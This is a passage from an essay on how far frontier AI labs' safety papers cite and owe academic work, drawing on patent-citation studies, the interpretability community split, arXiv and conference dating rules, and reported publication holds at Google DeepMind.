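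- Inventors who had moved from another firm in the previous five years reported slightly more outside knowledge, and their patents had about 10% more references.
- Patents with an American equivalent had 85% more references, although their inventors reported no more outside knowledge. American law penalises applicants who conceal relevant earlier work that they know of.

The last of these is an error of commission on a large scale, and it comes entirely from the rules under which people cite. (Corsino and colleagues also found that the reason for filing a patent affects whether firms cite what they used, which bears on deliberate omission, a subject for the next section.)

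As a check, Corsino and colleagues ran a similar analysis for knowledge from public research, and did not find two of the gaps in citations that Roach and Cohen had reported. Inventors who formally collaborated with public institutions cited those institutions' patents 42% more, and firms' basic research also showed up in the citations. They suggest that these collaborations transfer written knowledge that public institutions patent. It is hard to say why the two studies disagree, because they differ in period, patent office and respondents, and the later one had no data on references to publications. Contract work can evidently show up in citations, and whether it does seems to depend on whether it produces something to cite. Both studies found that firms that habitually cite more do so for reasons unrelated to what they used.

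### From patents to safety papers

The references in a safety paper serve a different purpose from those in a patent. Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat (2018) explain in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Science with In-Text Patent Citations* that the list on the front page of an American patent is there to help decide whether the invention is new and non-obvious. Applicants must disclose relevant work they know of, even if they learned of it after finishing the invention. They do not have to disclose the tools they used or the research that drew their attention to the problem.

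Patents also mention other work in their descriptive text, where inventors explain an invention's background and how to make it. These mentions are closer to scholarly references than front-page citations are, and only 24% of the front-page references to academic articles also appear in the text. Bryan and colleagues returned to the Carnegie Mellon Survey and counted both kinds by hand in 6,148 patents from 614 firms. In every model they tried, references in the text predicted managers' reported use of public research better than front-page references did. In *Reliance on Science by Inventors*, Marx and Fuegi (2020) repeated two published studies that had used only front-page references. They found that leaving out references in the text understates the link between academic science and commercial invention.

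This is the best available reason to expect scholarly citations to reflect what researchers used more accurately than the citations Roach and Cohen tested. Bryan and colleagues also compared 171 biotechnology patents with journal articles based on the same research. The articles had about 30 references each, of which an average of 6.9 appeared in the patent's text and 4.1 on its front page. That comparison is less useful here because it treats the article's reference list as the record of what the inventors drew on, which the author survey gives reason to doubt.

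Several of these errors should be smaller in safety papers than in patents. Researchers don't add references to a paper to defend against a patent suit, although they may add some out of courtesy or worry about reviewers. They also have to describe their methods, so they are more likely to cite outside work that helped them finish a project than they would be in a patent. Labs also do basic research that can't be patented, and if they publish it, the papers can cite the outside work it drew on.

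Academic training may well have a stronger effect on citations in safety papers, since many of the people who write them learned to cite at university. If Roach and Cohen's preferred explanation is right, a long reference list from such a team partly reflects academic courtesy.

Private channels remain the largest gap in the citation evidence. Labs learn from contractors, fellows, interns and visiting academics, and much of what these people pass on is never written down. Some of them do appear in a paper's author list or, where there are any, its acknowledgements. A fellow who runs the experiments will usually be an author, but a visiting academic who suggests the approach in conversation may get only a line of thanks, which rarely explains the contribution, or no mention at all. The result for inventors who changed firms offers some hope that new hires bring their references with them,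 but the extra 10% is a small effect.

These results are also a reason to be cautious about ranking the labs by their citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the same industry, and within industries the correlation between patent citations and reported use was at most 0.16. Scholarly citations would probably track reported use more closely, but nobody has measured by how much. If one lab's papers cited twice as much academic work as another's, the difference might still have more to do with citation habits than with how much academic work each lab used.

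### A survey nobody has done

There appears to be no survey or interview study from 2025 or 2026 that asks frontier labs' safety researchers what outside work they used. In *Measuring Knowledge Flows from Public Research*, a talk at a National Academies workshop, Roach (2011) proposed asking companies how much a recent important project had used findings from universities and government labs. A version for safety researchers could ask about one paper at a time, before the author looks at its references, with separate questions about reading, conversations, contractors and new colleagues.

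This survey would be a weaker check than the one Roach and Cohen had. Their method works because managers' answers and patent citations have different sources of error. The researchers who write a safety paper's references would also answer the survey, so someone who had forgotten an academic source, or preferred not to admit using it, would probably leave it out of both. Asking contractors, former fellows and visiting academics the same questions would help, because they have their own memories of the work and, if anything, a motive to exaggerate academic influence.

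## Missing citations, deliberate and innocent

If a safety researcher told such a survey about a university preprint that the lab's paper never mentions, we would know that the paper under-cites, but not why. Under-citation means leaving out work that the authors used or that is plainly relevant, whatever the reason. Strategic under-citation is narrower, and a charge of it has four parts:

- Knowledge: the people who chose the references knew of the work before the paper came out.
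- Relevance: the work was close enough that an informed reader would expect to see it.
- Omission: the work appears nowhere in the paper, including the appendices.
- Advantage: the authors left it out in order to gain something.

Readers can check whether a citation is missing, and experts can often agree on whether the uncited work was relevant. Whether the writers knew about the work and left it out to gain an advantage depends on what they were thinking. Even their knowledge is hard to establish when a paper has thirty authors, because the only one who had read the preprint may have run experiments and never worked on the related-work section.

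The charge of strategic under-citation is also separate from intellectual debt. A lab under-cites strategically if it finds a preprint a week before publishing and leaves it out to look original, even though it owes the preprint nothing. If a lab took its method from a preprint and then forgot the source, it owes a real debt, although nobody meant to hide it.

### Motives for leaving work out and for citing it

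The obvious motive for omitting a paper's closest precedent is to make the paper look more original, and that temptation is the same in a university as in a company. Companies may have further reasons, which economists have studied mainly in patents. According to a review of that research by Corsino and colleagues, an applicant who omits earlier inventions may obtain a broader patent or avoid a rejection, and a company with many patents runs less risk in doing so because others are less likely to sue it. Leydig's *When Disclosing Less Can Help You Out*, a law firm's note to clients, also warns that citing someone's patent can later help its owner argue that an infringement was wilful.

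Not all of this carries over to safety papers. Leaving an academic paper out of a lab's own publication does little to help its patents, because earlier work counts against a patent whether or not the inventors cited it. Dropping a reference also does very little to hide which method a lab's product uses if the methods section still describes the technique, since a specialist will recognise it. A lab serious about secrecy would describe less, or not publish.

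A lab may avoid citing a rival so as not to advertise it. This motive is more plausible when the rival is another lab than when it is a university group, which sells no competing model. Even between companies, rivalry does not always suppress citations. Corsino and colleagues found slightly more references where inventors had drawn on competitors, and they point out that companies in this position have reason to cite more, because citing lowers the risk of a lawsuit.

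Some motives favour citing. Patent applicants disclose more earlier work when a patent is valuable, since losing it in court would cost more than accepting a narrower one. Safety researchers don't face that legal risk, but a reference takes only one line, and the people they leave out may be their reviewers or colleagues they hope to hire. Citing an independent university result can also make a lab's safety finding more believable. The closest evidence on how these motives balance out in practice comes from a dispute about patents.

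### Do patent applicants withhold what they know?

American patents seem ideal for detecting strategic under-citation. Applicants must disclose any earlier work they know of that bears on whether they deserve the patent, and a court can make the patent unenforceable if they don't. An examiner also searches independently and adds references the applicant did not supply, so an outsider can see many of the gaps.

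Alcácer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent citations as a measure of knowledge flows*, found that examiners had added two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and every citation on 40% of patents. Most of these additions aren't evidence that applicants concealed earlier work, because applicants have no duty to search for it and can't disclose what they have never seen.

*Strategic Citation* (Lampe, 2012) estimated that patent applicants withheld between 21% and 33% of relevant citations. Lampe inferred what a company knew from its own earlier patents. If a company had cited a document before, and an examiner then added the same document to one of its later patents, he counted the citation as withheld. For example, if a company's new patents contained 100 relevant references to documents that its older patents also cited, and examiners had added 25 of them, the withholding rate would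 be 25%.

The rate also varied in ways that suggested strategy. It depended on the size of a company's patent portfolio and on signs of a patent's value, and it was significantly lower for chemicals and drugs. In those industries a single patent can protect a whole product, so a company has more to lose if a court throws the patent out. After checking other explanations, Lampe reported that the results did not reflect how familiar inventors and attorneys were with the documents, differences between examiners, or the inventor's nationality.

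Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2023) disputed Lampe's method and conclusion in *Strategic Citation: A Reassessment*, published in the same journal as his paper. They argued that his design was inconsistent with the law, including how courts identify strategic withholding, and with the patent office's standard procedures. They then compiled more comprehensive data and found no evidence in it that applicants withhold citations.

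According to *Duty of Disclosure for Patent Applicants*, an ACC Docket article for company lawyers, an earlier version of their work from 2016 used internal patent-office data to show that applicants had not withheld most of the citations that Lampe counted as withheld.

Under the manual of the USPTO, the American patent office, applicants meet their duty of disclosure if either they submit the material information or the office cites it. An applicant therefore doesn't need to submit a document that the examiner has already found. Some of the references that patents attribute to examiners also came from applicants originally. So the label on a reference doesn't reliably show who knew about it, or even who raised it.

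Companies' routines could also explain some of the patterns that looked strategic. ACC Docket describes two ways of handling known references. With "cross-citing", a company automatically copies references between all its related applications, while with "targeted review" a lawyer reads each reference and decides whether it is relevant. Companies tend to use cross-citing for large families of valuable patents and targeted review for isolated, less valuable ones. A valuable patent might have fewer missing citations because software or a paralegal copied all the references across.

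On average, a reference in one patent from a family of 20 appears in only about 13 of the other 19. Some of the missing references may be irrelevant to the patents that omit them, and others may have been left out by mistake. A company's earlier citation of a document is therefore weak evidence that it later left the document out deliberately.

It is unclear how much an applicant would gain by hiding a document. In *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?* (2013), Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat followed more than a thousand applications and found that examiners effectively ignored almost everything applicants submitted. If so, disclosing a document would rarely have hurt an application during examination. ACC Docket reports that Kuhn and colleagues also dispute this finding and think misleading data led scholars to exaggerate how strongly examiners prefer their own searches.

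On the available evidence, the reassessment is more convincing because it used fuller records of what applicants had submitted. Some applicants may still hide documents, but Lampe's figure of 21–33% should not be used to measure how often they do.

### What courts ask for as proof

Judges have faced the same problem in individual patent cases. They rarely have direct evidence of an intent to deceive, so they infer it from circumstances. For years, American courts could infer intent if an applicant had been grossly negligent or should have known that a document mattered. Accusations of deceit became routine, appearing in 40% of patent cases according to ACC Docket.

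In 2011 a federal appeals court raised the standard in *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company*. The accuser must now prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the applicant knew of the omitted document, knew that the patent office would not have granted the patent if it had seen the document, and deliberately withheld it. A court may not infer intent from the document's importance alone. The patent's owner does not have to offer an innocent explanation until the accuser has produced strong enough evidence of intent.

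That last rule is useful when a lab doesn't respond to a complaint about its references, because the authors may have no good answer or may never have seen the complaint. A reader who only wants to know what probably happened needs less proof than a court that can strike down a patent. But the reader also has much less to work with than Lampe, who could draw on a legal duty to disclose, examiners who searched for missing references, and a large body of comparable patents. Even so, his conclusion did not hold up against better records.

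Inferring intent from a missing citation is also risky because most omissions could be innocent, even if authors who want to hide a precedent omit it three times as often as everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 lab papers each have a close academic precedent. In 50 cases the authors know of it and want to hide it, and 45 of those papers leave it out. In the other 950 cases nobody wants to hide anything, but 30% of the papers, or 285, leave it out anyway. Of the 330 omissions, 45 would then be deliberate, or about 14%.

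### Innocent explanations and how to test them

The best general test is to look at which works are missing. Authors who want to appear original have the most reason to omit the works that most undermine that appearance. They can safely cite a university group's less relevant papers while leaving out the one that got there first. Under most innocent explanations, whether a work is missing has little to do with how much it undermines a paper's apparent originality. A single missing reference can't show a pattern, so the test works best on several papers by the same team.

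A citation may be missing because nobody on the team had come across the work. This is less likely if the paper cites three others that discuss the missing work at length, although authors do cite papers they haven't read. Adding the citation after someone points out the omission is barely evidence of ignorance, because authors who hid the work also have good reason to add it once someone has noticed, and those who didn't know about it have little reason to refuse. The team's next paper is more informative. If the authors publicly acknowledged the omission and then leave out the same work where it is equally relevant, ignorance no longer explains its absence.

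A researcher may remember an idea but forget where it came from. If the same researcher cited the source in an older paper or talk, critics may take this as proof of bad faith. Lampe drew the same inference about companies, and it has the same weakness here, because the earlier citation shows only that the researcher once knew of the work, not whether they have since forgotten it or are hiding it. The time since that citation helps a little in judging which is more likely, since people are more likely to forget something they read five years ago than something they presented last month. Successive versions of a preprint can help more. If the first version cites the work and the second does not, the authors probably didn't forget it in between, although they may have cut the passage to save space.

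The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when a field absorbs an idea so completely that people use it without citing its origin. Few papers that train a neural network cite the first description of the standard training method, and nobody thinks they are concealing it. The test is whether researchers with nothing to gain from the omission leave out the same source. If university papers on the topic omit it as often as the lab's papers do, there is no reason to single out the lab.

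Corsino and colleagues mention a case from industry that may be partly of this kind. Nelson (2009) studied organisations that had developed and licensed products based on Stanford University's patents on recombinant DNA, a basic technique of genetic engineering. More than 82% of them never cited those patents in their own patents. They were probably not hiding the source, since the licensing left a record of it. The technique had become a standard tool, and patents don't have to cite the tools behind an invention. This explanation doesn't apply to a lab that omits a six-week-old preprint, because no field absorbs an idea that quickly.

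Some authors prefer to cite work from only the last few years, and the average reference in AI is about five years old. If that preference explains missing citations, older work should be missing regardless of who wrote it. A paper that cites its own lab's research from 2019 but no university research from that year needs another explanation, perhaps simply that its authors know their colleagues' work best.

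**Reference lists drafted with language models.** Language models tend to suggest papers that are already well cited, and they sometimes invent papers. Authors who rely on these suggestions will tend to miss a little-known university preprint. Invented references elsewhere in the list are a strong sign that nobody checked it. A list without them may still have come from a language model, because a tool that searches a database before answering may list only real papers and still put the famous ones first. If this explanation is right, obscure papers by the lab's own employees should be missing too. The authors are still responsible for the list, but such omissions are careless rather than strategic. An author who knew of the preprint, noticed that it was missing and didn't add it could still be suspected of leaving it out deliberately.

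### Separate vocabularies

Authors can also miss relevant work because it uses different terms. A search for one term won't find papers that use another, and a researcher who comes across those papers may not realize they are about the same thing. The best-documented example in AI safety is interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that study how language models work internally. The older one grew out of natural language processing, was publishing analyses of language models by 2016, and had its own popular workshop from 2018. The younger one, which took the name "mechanistic interpretability", began with a series of posts about image-recognition networks that OpenAI researchers published from 2020. Some of those researchers later moved to Anthropic and continued the work on language models. Saphra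 and Wiegreffe write that current research is "often reinventing" the older community's methods and rediscovering its findings. The table shows some of the parallels they draw.

| Earlier work on language | Later work with similar methods or aims |
|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting the vectors that represent words, popular from 2013 | Steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activity |
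| Probes, simple models trained to read grammatical information from a network's internal states | Linear probes for other concepts, and the "logit lens", which reads a model's intermediate states as if they were its final output |
| Linking single neurons to sentiment, syntax or bias | Circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task |
| Using attention maps, which show the words a model draws on, to explain its output | Assigning specific behaviour to individual attention heads, the components that produce those maps |

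They trace the split to a "historical accident". When the mechanistic researchers began, people in machine learning tended to regard image recognition as the core of the field and language as an application. Saphra had earlier found that papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2020 cited the main computer-vision conference more than three times as often as any main language conference. Chris Olah, who coined the new name, has said he wanted to distinguish his approach from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. His approach was new in computer vision, but the trouble came when the researchers moved to language models, where another community was already pursuing similar goals.

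Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. A student who learns the field from one of them and later joins a lab may leave work from 2018 out of their citations without meaning to.

Saphra and Wiegreffe have a stake in this history, since both have published in the older tradition and some of the earlier papers they list are their own. They also sort papers into the two communities by the authors' backgrounds and contacts, so some of the separation follows from their definition. But they credit Anthropic's newer research on "induction heads", attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, with going beyond earlier studies. Those studies had described single heads, while the Anthropic researchers explained how pairs of heads work together.

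It also matters whether the younger community reinvented the older methods or borrowed them. If it reinvented them, the two communities did parallel work, though the older researchers can still reasonably ask for a citation. If the newer methods descend from the older ones, as Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest for steering vectors, there may be a debt, possibly through several papers in between. We can't tell which happened from a list of parallels.

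Comparing a lab's researchers who trained in natural language processing with those who didn't is a fairly good test of whether vocabulary or strategy explains its omissions. If vocabulary is the cause, the first group should cite the older work much more often, even though both groups have the same employer and the same reasons to look original. If the lab discourages such citations, both groups should omit the older work. The comparison isn't perfect, because people with different training also choose different topics, but anyone could make it from public papers and CVs.

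### Complaints on record

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made a sharper version of the complaint on the podcast AXRP (2023) while discussing his blog series, the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He criticized what he called "the AI safety interpretability community", in which he included researchers at Anthropic as well as several non-profits and smaller companies.

One of Casper's examples concerns the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Explaining a network as a set of understandable steps amounts to writing a program that does what the network does. Computer scientists had long studied the related problems of program synthesis (generating a program that meets a specification), program induction (inferring one from examples) and translation between programming languages. He thought safety researchers had missed the connection, and that this had led to a lot of unproductive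 work on toy problems.

Casper's other example was the research on "polysemanticity", where one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, and "superposition", the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. In a comment under the username scasper, he wrote that the community's work on these topics had created "generational confusion and insularity". He was replying to a reader who had pointed him to a defence of "reframing", the practice of restating known ideas in new terms. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive, but not that it is always good or that it justified what he saw as redundant, isolated work.

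The defence has some merit, since describing an old problem in a new way can lead researchers to new experiments. But they can still cite the people who had the idea first, so a useful new vocabulary doesn't excuse a missing reference. Critics also make mistakes. In another post in the sequence, Casper thanked Neel Nanda, a prominent mechanistic interpretability researcher, for correcting his misunderstanding of the arguments in the induction-heads paper.

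Casper describes a failure to understand, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe an accident, so none of them alleges strategic under-citation. Both accounts imply that many of the researchers did not know the earlier work or did not see that it was relevant, in which case they could not have left it out strategically. Both accounts also cover a whole community, including academics and independent researchers, so they cannot establish why a particular lab paper lacks a particular reference.

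To study how authors respond when told of a missing citation, a reader would need a complaint that names the missing work, the authors' reply, and the reference list before and after. Nobody appears to have collected such cases for the frontier labs' safety papers. Some of the material exists in published conference reviews and in successive versions of arXiv preprints, but papers that appear only on a lab's website would be harder to include. A collection would show how often authors accept that they missed something relevant. It would reveal much less about what they knew beforehand, since an author can add a reference and thank the person who suggested it without saying whether the work was new to them.

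## What a preprint date fixes and what it leaves open

A preprint has several dates, and readers can easily use the wrong one, though dates seem easier to interpret than citations because they don't require guessing an author's motives.

On 17 February 2023 the New York Times reported that OpenAI was experimenting with a way to watermark ChatGPT's text so that software could identify it as machine-written. The article linked to a "recent paper" from the University of Maryland on a similar method, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). In July, *Watermarking text?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, pointed out that arXiv dated the paper 6 June 2023, nearly four months after the newspaper had cited it. That was the date of the third version, which arXiv showed because it displays the newest version by default. The researchers had posted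 the first version on 24 January and the second on 27 January.

Here the error was obvious, because a newspaper can't cite a paper that hasn't been published yet. It would have been much harder to spot if a lab had published a similar method on, say, 1 April. A reader who relied on the June date would have concluded that the lab was more than nine weeks ahead of the university group, when it was actually more than nine weeks behind. The next section covers OpenAI's own work on watermarking.

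Other sources can also repeat the wrong date. A University of Maryland web page lists *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, as "Original work published June 2023", but the Astrophysics Data System, a research database, gives January 2023. Somebody probably took the June date from the revision.

Anyone who collects dates for thousands of papers automatically can mistake the date of a revision for the date of first submission. Beckenbach (2025), in *created timestamp in OAI-PMH*, a question on an arXiv discussion forum, reported that the "created" field in arXiv's metadata feed gave June 2025 for a preprint first submitted in 2021. arXiv replied that the feed generally describes the latest version, and that a different format, arXivRaw, is the best source for earlier ones. If a study used the "created" field to compare labs with universities, whichever side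 revised its preprints more would appear to have published later than it did.

The submission history on a paper's arXiv page lists every version. The first four digits of the paper's identifier give the year and month in which arXiv first announced it, which was January 2023 for the watermark paper.

### Submission, announcement and revision

The first-version date records when an author submitted the paper, which becomes public a little later. According to *Availability of submissions*, an arXiv help page, papers that arrive before 14:00 US Eastern time from Monday to Thursday normally become public at 20:00 the same day. arXiv makes no announcements on Fridays or Saturdays, so the routine delay ranges from 6 to 78 hours. The year and month in the identifier come from the announcement date, so a paper submitted on the afternoon of Friday 30 January 2026 would normally have a January first-version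 date and a February identifier.

Moderation can add to the delay. arXiv runs automated and human checks on each submission and may put it on hold. According to arXiv's support pages, most holds end within 48 hours (*Why is my submission on Hold?*), but the process may take several days because of the volume of papers (*Submission Status*). A paper on hold doesn't expire, so a long hold is possible.

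Authors can change a preprint's date without meaning to. Under arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, an author who pulls a paper back to fix an error before arXiv announces it, and then resubmits it, will get a later date, and the version history won't include the first attempt.

These delays matter only when two papers appear within days of each other. Suppose a university group submits a preprint on Thursday afternoon, a lab submits a similar paper on Saturday, and arXiv announces the group's preprint on Sunday evening. The group's submission date is two days earlier, but nobody at the lab could have read the preprint on arXiv before submitting. The announcement date is therefore the better guide to when strangers could first read a paper, though the submission date is the better guide to when it existed.

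The first version may also lack the result in dispute. Authors often add experiments in revisions, and arXiv sometimes asks them to keep more drastic changes under one identifier. *Submission Version Availability* explains that someone who makes several attempts at a famous proof may have to post them all as versions of one paper, even if the content changes completely. If authors merge two short papers, the combined paper replaces one of them and keeps its original date, although half of the content may have come from the other. If they split a long paper, one part keeps the old identifier and the others get new ones, so a result can look newer than it is. To date a result, a reader therefore has to open the old versions and find the earliest one that contains it.

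### Conference systems, lab websites and code

Many machine-learning conferences handle submissions on OpenReview, a website that can preserve an earlier text than arXiv does. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR required abstracts by 11 September 2026 and full papers by 16 September. Authors could upload the paper at any time before the second deadline, so an entry on the site may be several days older than the paper in it. After that deadline, they could not change the paper until the release of the reviews, scheduled for 29 October. They may then revise it until 11 November, and ICLR compares the revised file with the original.

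ICLR's record of a submission shows what the paper contained on a known day, even if its authors wait months before posting it elsewhere. ICLR also keeps rejected papers and papers withdrawn after the deadline, and reveals their authors' names. If a lab published a method in June after ICLR had rejected its paper on that method the previous December, the rejected submission would show that the lab had the method by that September's deadline.

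The date on a lab's own research page is weaker evidence than a preprint date, because the lab chooses the date and can edit the text without updating it. Some public repositories have a similar weakness. Figshare's *how to edit the publication timeline on your item* explains how depositors can change the dates on the public record, including the date the work first appeared online. Depositors may have a good reason to enter an earlier date, such as having first posted the work elsewhere, but readers still have to take their word for it. A copy of a lab's page in an independent web archive is more reliable, because it shows that the page existed in that form by the day it was copied, though the page may be older.

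Forum software usually dates a post when it goes up, and the dates of readers' replies provide a check. But authors can often edit a post later, so a sentence in a post from March may have been added in May. A reply that quotes the sentence is good evidence that it was there when the reply appeared.

Code can be the oldest trace of a project, since a team may start writing it months before the paper. Most researchers store code with a program called Git, which records each saved change, or "commit", with a date. But Git takes that date from the programmer's computer, and the programmer can change it. A team can also keep its code private for a year and then publish all the commits in an afternoon. Outsiders then have only the team's word for when it did the work, and can confirm only the date the code became public.

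### What a reliable date establishes

A reliable public date firmly establishes only that a result existed by that date. If the first version of a university group's preprint is from 10 March and contains the result, the group had the result by 10 March, and possibly earlier.

A preprint's date doesn't show when the idea arose. Someone might have thought of it shortly before the preprint appeared, or included it in a grant application two years earlier. The same is true of a lab's paper, so comparing the two dates can establish who published first but not who had the idea first.

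The date also doesn't show when other people learned of the result. Researchers send drafts to colleagues, give talks and describe unfinished work in conversation, so someone at a lab may have known about the university result in December. Conference reviewers may also read a paper before the public does. NeurIPS forbids them to use ideas, code or results from a submission before it is public, but an outsider can't check that every reviewer complies. But a preprint may also be online for a year before anyone at the lab reads it.

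Researchers know that a date can support a claim to priority, which affects when they publish. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints of their submissions partly to give them "the date-stamp of a public preprint". A group that fears being second may post an incomplete version and fill it in later, while a more careful group with the same result finishes its checks first. If their papers appear two weeks apart, the order may reflect only how cautious each group was.

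### Comparing the gap with the time the work takes

In the invented case that opened the discussion, a lab published six weeks after a university preprint, and the lab's defenders argued that nobody runs experiments on that scale in six weeks. This kind of argument is sensible because, if the whole project grew out of the preprint, the lab needed time to take up the idea, run the experiments and write the paper. The table gives invented figures for these steps.

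| Step | Fastest plausible time | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the preprint and plan the project | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| Run the experiments | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Write the paper | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Total | 7 weeks | 20 weeks |

A gap of only three weeks would be less than half the shortest plausible time for the project, so the project almost certainly did not begin when someone at the lab read the public preprint.

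A preprint posted two weeks before a lab's paper could still have led to a late change in that paper. In that time, a researcher could read the preprint, borrow one technique from it, rerun a single experiment and rewrite two paragraphs.

Nor does it rule out an earlier draft. If someone at the lab saw a draft 13 weeks before the preprint came out, the lab had 16 weeks rather than three, which is more than enough for a fast team. To allow for this, and for delays at the lab's end, we can calculate the time that the lab had for the work:

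time available = gap + head start − hold

The gap runs from the preprint's release to the lab's publication. The head start is how long before the preprint's release someone at the lab learned of the work, and it is zero if they learned of it on the day. The hold is a publication hold, which is a delay that an employer imposes between a finished paper and its release. (Reports of actual holds at the labs come in the next section.)

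A publication hold can make a lab look much more indebted than it is. Suppose a lab finishes a paper on 1 February, a university group releases a similar preprint on 1 March, and the lab publishes on 1 August after a six-month hold. Outsiders see a gap of 22 weeks, which is longer than the typical project in the table, and may reasonably suspect that the lab built on the preprint. Subtracting the 26-week hold leaves −4 weeks, which means the lab finished its paper four weeks before the preprint appeared.

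| Invented case | Gap | Head start | Hold | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap | 3 weeks | 0 | 0 | 3 weeks |
| Short gap, draft seen early | 3 weeks | 13 weeks | 0 | 16 weeks |
| Long gap, six-month hold | 22 weeks | 0 | 26 weeks | −4 weeks |
| Long gap, draft seen early, six-month hold | 22 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 9 weeks |

As the last row shows, a hold alone doesn't rule out borrowing. With nine weeks available, a fast team could have done the whole project after seeing the draft. A hold also leaves more time for small borrowings. Unless the lab locked the text on 1 February, its researchers could have read the preprint at any time in the spring and changed the text.

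Outsiders usually know only the gap between the two papers' dates. A critic can explain it by assuming the lab saw an early draft of the university group's paper, and a defender by assuming the lab held its own finished paper for a long time, but neither assumption is evidence. The lab can better show when it finished its paper, and the university group may be able to show whom it sent a draft to.

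The fastest plausible time is also uncertain and depends on the team. Researchers who already have the model, the data and most of the code may need days where others need a month. The lab in the opening case published after six weeks, so its defence would fail if the team could have worked one week faster than the table's seven-week minimum. Someone who has run similar experiments can estimate the time better than a reader who knows only that the model was large.

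### How much the gap should change a reader's mind

A short gap is usually stronger evidence against use than a long gap is for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab paper follows the preprint within three weeks in 0.5% of cases in which the lab built its project on the preprint, and in 10% of cases of parallel work. The likelihood ratio for use is then 0.005 / 0.10, or 1/20. The first reader from the opening example, who began at odds of 3 to 1, would go from a 75% probability of use to about 13%. The second, who began at 1 to 4, would go from 20% to about 1%.

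Now suppose the gap is between four and six months, and such gaps occur in 40% of cases where the lab used the preprint and 20% of cases where it worked in parallel. The likelihood ratio is only 2, so the first reader would go from 75% to about 86%, and the second from 20% to about 33%. The lab had time to use the preprint, but a lab that worked independently could easily have published in the same months.

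These figures compare a lab that worked in parallel with one that used the preprint for its whole project. If the accusation is that the lab borrowed one trick, a three-week gap could be nearly as common among labs that borrowed as among labs that worked in parallel, so it would hardly change either reader's estimate.

### What conferences count as contemporaneous

Conferences need a simple rule for recent work because reviewers can't investigate who had read which papers. The table compares the 2026 rules of NeurIPS and ICLR, described earlier, with those of ICML, the third big machine-learning conference.

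| Conference | Work that counts as contemporaneous | Papers available only as preprints |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Published at a peer-reviewed venue on or after 24 July 2025, two months before the deadline | Authors need not compare their work with them, whatever their age |
| ICML | Public less than two months before the deadline of 28 January 2026 | The same rule applies |
| NeurIPS | Online after 1 March 2026 | The same rule applies |

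ICML also asks less of authors than the other two do. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors "are not required (but still welcome) to discuss" such work. NeurIPS asks for a discussion and, "to the degree feasible", experimental comparisons.

ICML makes an exception if the two papers share authors, because the shared authors would have known about both. This could matter for a lab paper with a university co-author who has just published something similar elsewhere.

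The length of the window is a convention, and changing it does not change how independent anyone's research was. ICLR's guide for its 2025 meeting described the window as "four months", although the cut-off it gave, 1 July 2024, was only three months before the 1 October deadline. A year later the window was two months.

The choice of conference can also change whether a preprint counts as prior work. Suppose a university group posted a preprint on 15 December 2025 and has not published it anywhere else. If a lab submitted a similar paper to ICML in January 2026, the preprint counted as concurrent and the lab didn't have to discuss it. If the lab sent the same paper to NeurIPS later that year, the preprint counted as prior work, and a reviewer could recommend rejection because the lab's result added too little to it. Under ICLR's 2026 rules, the lab would never have had to compare its work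 with the preprint. The choice of conference has no bearing on whether the lab's researchers actually used the preprint.

Even the dates are open to judgement. At NeurIPS, the area chair (the senior reviewer in charge of a submission) decides difficult cases, including how to determine when a paper came out.

ICML's rule is the easiest to misread, because it tells reviewers that recent papers "should be viewed as independent (concurrent) research". ICML applies the rule without checking what the authors had read, so it isn't evidence that a lab worked independently. ICML separately requires authors to cite publications that "have significantly influenced the nature of the work", with no exception for recent ones. If a lab's researchers took their method from a preprint that came out three weeks before the deadline, they would still have to cite it.

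## Unpublished work inside labs

Reference lists and publication dates come only from documents that a lab has released. Outsiders see little of a lab's abandoned projects, results awaiting approval, or methods that went straight into a product. These gaps can make a lab seem to owe more or less to outside work than it does. If a lab reaches a result first but doesn't publish it, an outside group that publishes later looks like the originator. The lab's own uses of outside work can also go unrecorded, since a project that never becomes a paper has no reference list.

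Suppose a lab tries ten methods from university preprints and builds one into its next model without publishing anything. No citation records what the lab owes the university group behind that method. Suppose the lab's researchers also discover that a common safety test gives misleading results, but tell only their colleagues. When another university group publishes the same finding eight months later, readers assume that the university found it first. The published record understates the lab's debt in the first case and its priority in the second. Outsiders don't know which error is more common, so they can't correct the record by always adjusting it in the same direction.

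### Publication holds in practice

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an Investing.com summary, adds that researchers needed several approvals to publish.

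ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind's embargo lasts up to six months and that the lab barred some papers altogether. If six months is the maximum, the delay to any one paper could be much shorter, so readers comparing dates can't account for the embargo by simply subtracting six months from a paper's publication date.

DeepMind did not deny that its rules had changed. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), the company said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

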